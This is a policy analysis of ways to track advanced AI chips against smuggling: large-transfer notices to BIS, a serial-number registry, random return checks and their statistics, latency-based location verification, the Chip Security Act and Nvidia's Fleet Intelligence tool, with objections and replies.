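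*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that regulated advanced AI to an agreed standard could import the best chips. The agreement would start with unique chip IDs and a registry, then add chain-of-custody records and random audits, and later security features on the chips.

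### A notice for large transfers abroad

In June 2025 Grunewald and Fist drafted the text of a regulation, a leaner version of an earlier proposal of their own. It would apply when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location within three months and a foreign party or place was involved. The owner before the transfer would send BIS the purchase order, if there was one, and a spreadsheet with these details for each item:

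- the serial number, or whichever visible identifier is hardest to tamper with;
- the product name and export-control classification;
- whether the owner has declared the item lost;
- the new owner's name, address and telephone number;
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the site where the item will be;
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end.

The form has separate questions about the owner and the site, which would help in cases like Sorrel's, where the servers are in somebody else's data center. It has no question about the beneficial owner.

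Grunewald and Fist describe the deadline as a month, but their draft gives the owner until the last day of the following month. A seller could report a March 1 transfer as late as April 30. In the $120 million order described earlier, the chips left Malaysia weeks after they arrived, so BIS might have received the notice after they had left.

The legal basis for mandatory reporting is the EAR's chapter on special reports, which BIS already uses to make chip factories report on some of their customers. Grunewald and Fist modeled their proposed text on a reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras and think BIS could adopt it without a new law or a larger budget. The reporting duty would be separate from licensing, so it would also cover sales that need no license.

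Sales, gifts and transfers between affiliated companies would count as changes of owner, even if the chip stayed where it was, but leases and loans would not. A company could therefore use a leased server for years without appearing as its owner, though moving the server to another address would count as a change of location.

The draft is less clear about small orders. Its classification covers computers and assemblies that contain restricted chips, so a seller could argue that an eight-chip server is one item. Sorrel bought 72 servers from one reseller and 56 from another. Both resellers would have to report if each chip counts as an item, but neither would if each server does.

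The draft also doesn't specify whether the limit of 100 applies to each customer or to a seller's total foreign sales. If it applies to each customer, a group that had 30 companies order 16 chips each would avoid every report. If it applies to total foreign sales, a large distributor would have to report even its smallest foreign orders, and only small resellers would avoid reporting. The second reading would be far more useful for tracing, and it would add little work for distributors because they would be filing reports anyway.

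### A registry by serial number

A full registry would track every chip from the factory until it is scrapped. Its main addition to existing records would be sales inside the United States, which currently leave almost no federal record of the buyer.

| Event | Notification rule | Full registry |
|---|---|---|
| A California distributor sells eight servers to a Texas company | No report | New owner and site |
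| A reseller exports 72 servers to Malaysia | Report, if each chip counts as an item | New owner and site |
| A small foreign buyer resells two servers | Usually no report | New owner and site |
| A thief takes a server | No separate report | Owner reports the loss |
| A chip breaks and the owner scraps it | No report | Owner proves it, and the entry closes |

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS run such a registry for exported chips, ideally including those that foreign companies re-export. Officials could then check all other records against it. A registry could also require the buyer or the data center to confirm each delivery, and hold the seller responsible until then. In the Sorrel case, the Singapore reseller would have reported 56 servers and the data center could have confirmed only 40, so BIS would have seen the gap within weeks.

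*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

An owner could easily remove a chip from the registry by claiming it was broken. At the replacement rate described earlier, an owner of 2,000 chips would lose about nine a year, so a claim of 100 would justify an inspection. Shavit proposes that governments investigate whenever one owner loses a large number. The registry could also require owners to hand in broken chips before closing their entries, because some might be repairable.

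### Checks that could start within a year

In a study that first appeared in August 2026, Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that BIS, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year. They rated each check against state-linked buyers, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers whose main business is supplying forbidden customers.

| Check | Effectiveness | Burden on the owner's privacy |
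|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Declared use against line of business | Low | Not invasive |
| Stronger KYC checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Audits of sellers' KYC checks | Medium | Not invasive |
| Video inspections | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Audits of computing power that cloud companies supply | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive |
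| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location checks by response time | High | Not invasive |

A high rating means that all three groups would find the check hard to evade. The ratings are judgments, not test results, and some look generous. On-site inspections are rated high even though the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared replicas for such inspections, and Avellar and Grunewald themselves describe several ways to fool a location check. The ranking is still plausible, because a smuggler can forge an invoice without help, while producing a particular working chip on demand is much harder.

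BIS has too few officers to do many of these checks, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that it accredit private auditors. An auditor could inspect a data center, trace a sample of chips through the shipping papers, or review a seller's KYC files. Sellers would upload a report from an accredited auditor or screening company for every customer that bought more than a set number of chips in 12 months. BIS software would compare these reports with licenses and export filings and flag any customer whose report was missing. Avellar and Grunewald don't specify the number of chips, and no accreditation system exists yet.

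The usual danger is that an auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and repeating some of their checks, though this would use some of the staff time that the auditors are meant to save.

### Why a few hundred random checks can be enough

Random return requests depend on a registry, because BIS can't ask for a chip it has no record of. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and have the owners send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within a day or two. It could lend a replacement in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established carrier such as FedEx or DHL, so that an owner couldn't easily ship the chip from another country. They suggest starting in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore,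 Malaysia and Thailand. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a swapped serial number.

A chip on its own card is simple to remove, but in Nvidia's 72-chip racks several chips share a board, so removing one on request would put others out of service too.

A small number of random checks can be enough to reveal missing chips, by the same calculation as for the replica servers. If 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing chip.

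| Share missing | Missing from a stock of 1 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | About 30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 |

The total number of chips hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for 10 million chips as for 100,000.

The calculation assumes that BIS chooses every chip it checks at random and that owners can't predict the choice. It also assumes that a check on a missing chip always exposes it. If owners could pass off a substitute half the time, the chance of finding a missing chip would fall from 95 to 78 percent. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the missing chips are in the registry, because random draws can't select chips that a smuggler never registered.

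Finding one missing chip also doesn't locate the others. If 10,000 were missing from a million, 300 checks would find three of them on average, and some of those might be clerical errors. BIS would then have to investigate their owners. To test each of 100 large owners to the same standard, BIS would need 300 checks per owner, or 30,000 in all. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so BIS would need up to 30 inspectors to finish in a year.

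BIS would rarely contact small owners. Someone with 16 of the million chips would have about a 0.5 percent chance of having one picked in a sample of 300. BIS could draw separate samples for small owners or risky countries, but it would need many more checks to deter any particular small buyer.

### Testing the registry by location

Location verification could test registry entries without moving any chips. Suppose the registry lists a chip at a data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. A trusted server nearby times the chip's signed reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometers away. If the reply is too slow or never comes, BIS has a reason to inspect. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy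 at about 20 miles at best, so the method might fail to distinguish Johor Bahru from Singapore, just across the strait. It also cannot detect a change of owner within the same building or check a chip in a crate.

CSET considers this the most practical form of location verification if physical inspections follow up on the leads, but warns that it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Avellar and Grunewald explain that a smuggler could add delay to hide a chip's location, use unusually fast connections to make it appear elsewhere, or take over one of the trusted servers. Placing more servers near risky countries would make such evasion harder.

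Congress may soon make location verification compulsory for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require it, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), companies could comply through inspections, their own attestations or signals from the chips. Inspections and attestations could be much weaker than chip signals if companies simply vouch for themselves.

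The act is one of three chip bills in the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, released on December 8, 2026. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text was due before the House Rules Committee the next day and would then need final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new export controls within days. The controls were not law as of December 9, but being part of the defense bill gives them a strong chance of passing. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

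Nvidia already has software that does part of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centers. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia gave no start date.

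According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses response times and server data and covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all newer Blackwell chips, 100,000 would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, just over 1 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. The new requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't mention universities and private companies that keep a few servers for themselves.

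### Objections and replies

The chip industry's main public objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but "untested" is still fair because nobody has published a test against determined smugglers. The objection barely applies to a registry of serial numbers, which needs no new feature on the chip.

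Nvidia publicly argues for supervision that it runs itself, and says its expanded compliance program will "strengthen oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed worldwide." A company can introduce such a program faster than Congress can pass a law, and Nvidia can cut off customers who refuse to comply. But Nvidia can also change its own rules, and it sells the chips it would be checking. CSET would have a certified third party run the location system to avoid this conflict of interest.

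Cost is a weak objection for sellers and a stronger one for the government. Grunewald and Fist expect large sellers to automate their reports, because they probably track the information already, and small sellers to fill in a few forms by hand. The cost of location verification would also be trivial for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million to develop it and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run it. BIS, however, would have to build the database and investigate discrepancies. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could start within its existing budget, while Convergence Analysis doubted that the agency could enforce a registry without more money. That doubt seems justified, because BIS specialists were still using spreadsheets to search shipping records.

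Owners also have good reason to worry about commercial secrets, because rivals and foreign spies would like to see the registry. Thieves might also want a list of addresses that house $280,000 servers. BIS already keeps export filings confidential, and it could encrypt the registry and log every search. The draft by Grunewald and Fist falls short on security because it has sellers email their spreadsheets.

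A related fear is that the government would surveil lawful owners. An ownership record wouldn't reveal what anyone runs on a chip, and Shavit would exempt private individuals as long as they held only a small share of the total. That exemption would protect hobbyists, but straw purchasers could use it to avoid detection. Owners may also fear that registration would lead to further restrictions. Convergence Analysis lists as one benefit of a registry that it could lay the groundwork for limits on how much computing power an organization may have. The Constitution probably offers buyers little protection here, so any limit on later uses of the registry would have to be in the law that creates it.

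Foreign resellers might not report. Grunewald and Fist reply that this would violate the EAR, and that BIS could fine the reseller, put it on the Entity List and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it. These threats should work on an established distributor but, like existing penalties, not on a shell company. Convergence Analysis thought global reporting would require drastically expanding the rules on foreign-made products and would provoke American allies.

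Paying informants might help more than threatening resellers. Grunewald and Fist support a Senate bill modeled on an American securities program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Foreigners could claim the money too. The maximum fine for the Singapore reseller in the Sorrel case is $33.6 million. If BIS managed to collect that amount, a clerk who reported the missing servers could receive between $3.4 million and $10 million.

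Customers might also switch to suppliers that ask fewer questions. A rule covering all American chip designers would at least keep Nvidia from losing these sales to AMD. Grunewald and Fist argued in 2025 that demand was strong enough for Nvidia to sell the same chips to more trustworthy customers at home. They also cited data showing that only two of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips. Both points support their case for 2025, but the case will be weaker if demand falls or Chinese chips improve.

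The hardest objection to answer is that either approach could miss many of the chips already sold. In 2023 Shavit estimated that there were hundreds of thousands, some of which governments might never locate, and there are now many millions. The notification rule would cover an old chip only if it later changed hands or moved in a large enough transfer. A registry could require owners to declare the chips they have, as in the census discussed earlier, but owners of smuggled chips would have strong reasons not to declare them.

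Shavit expects old chips to matter less as newer ones become more powerful. Suppose a registry for new chips began when the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, and the total doubled every year. After three years, the old chips would provide only an eighth of the world's computing power. But all of them could still be in use, and the registry would not list an owner for any that had not been declared or resold.
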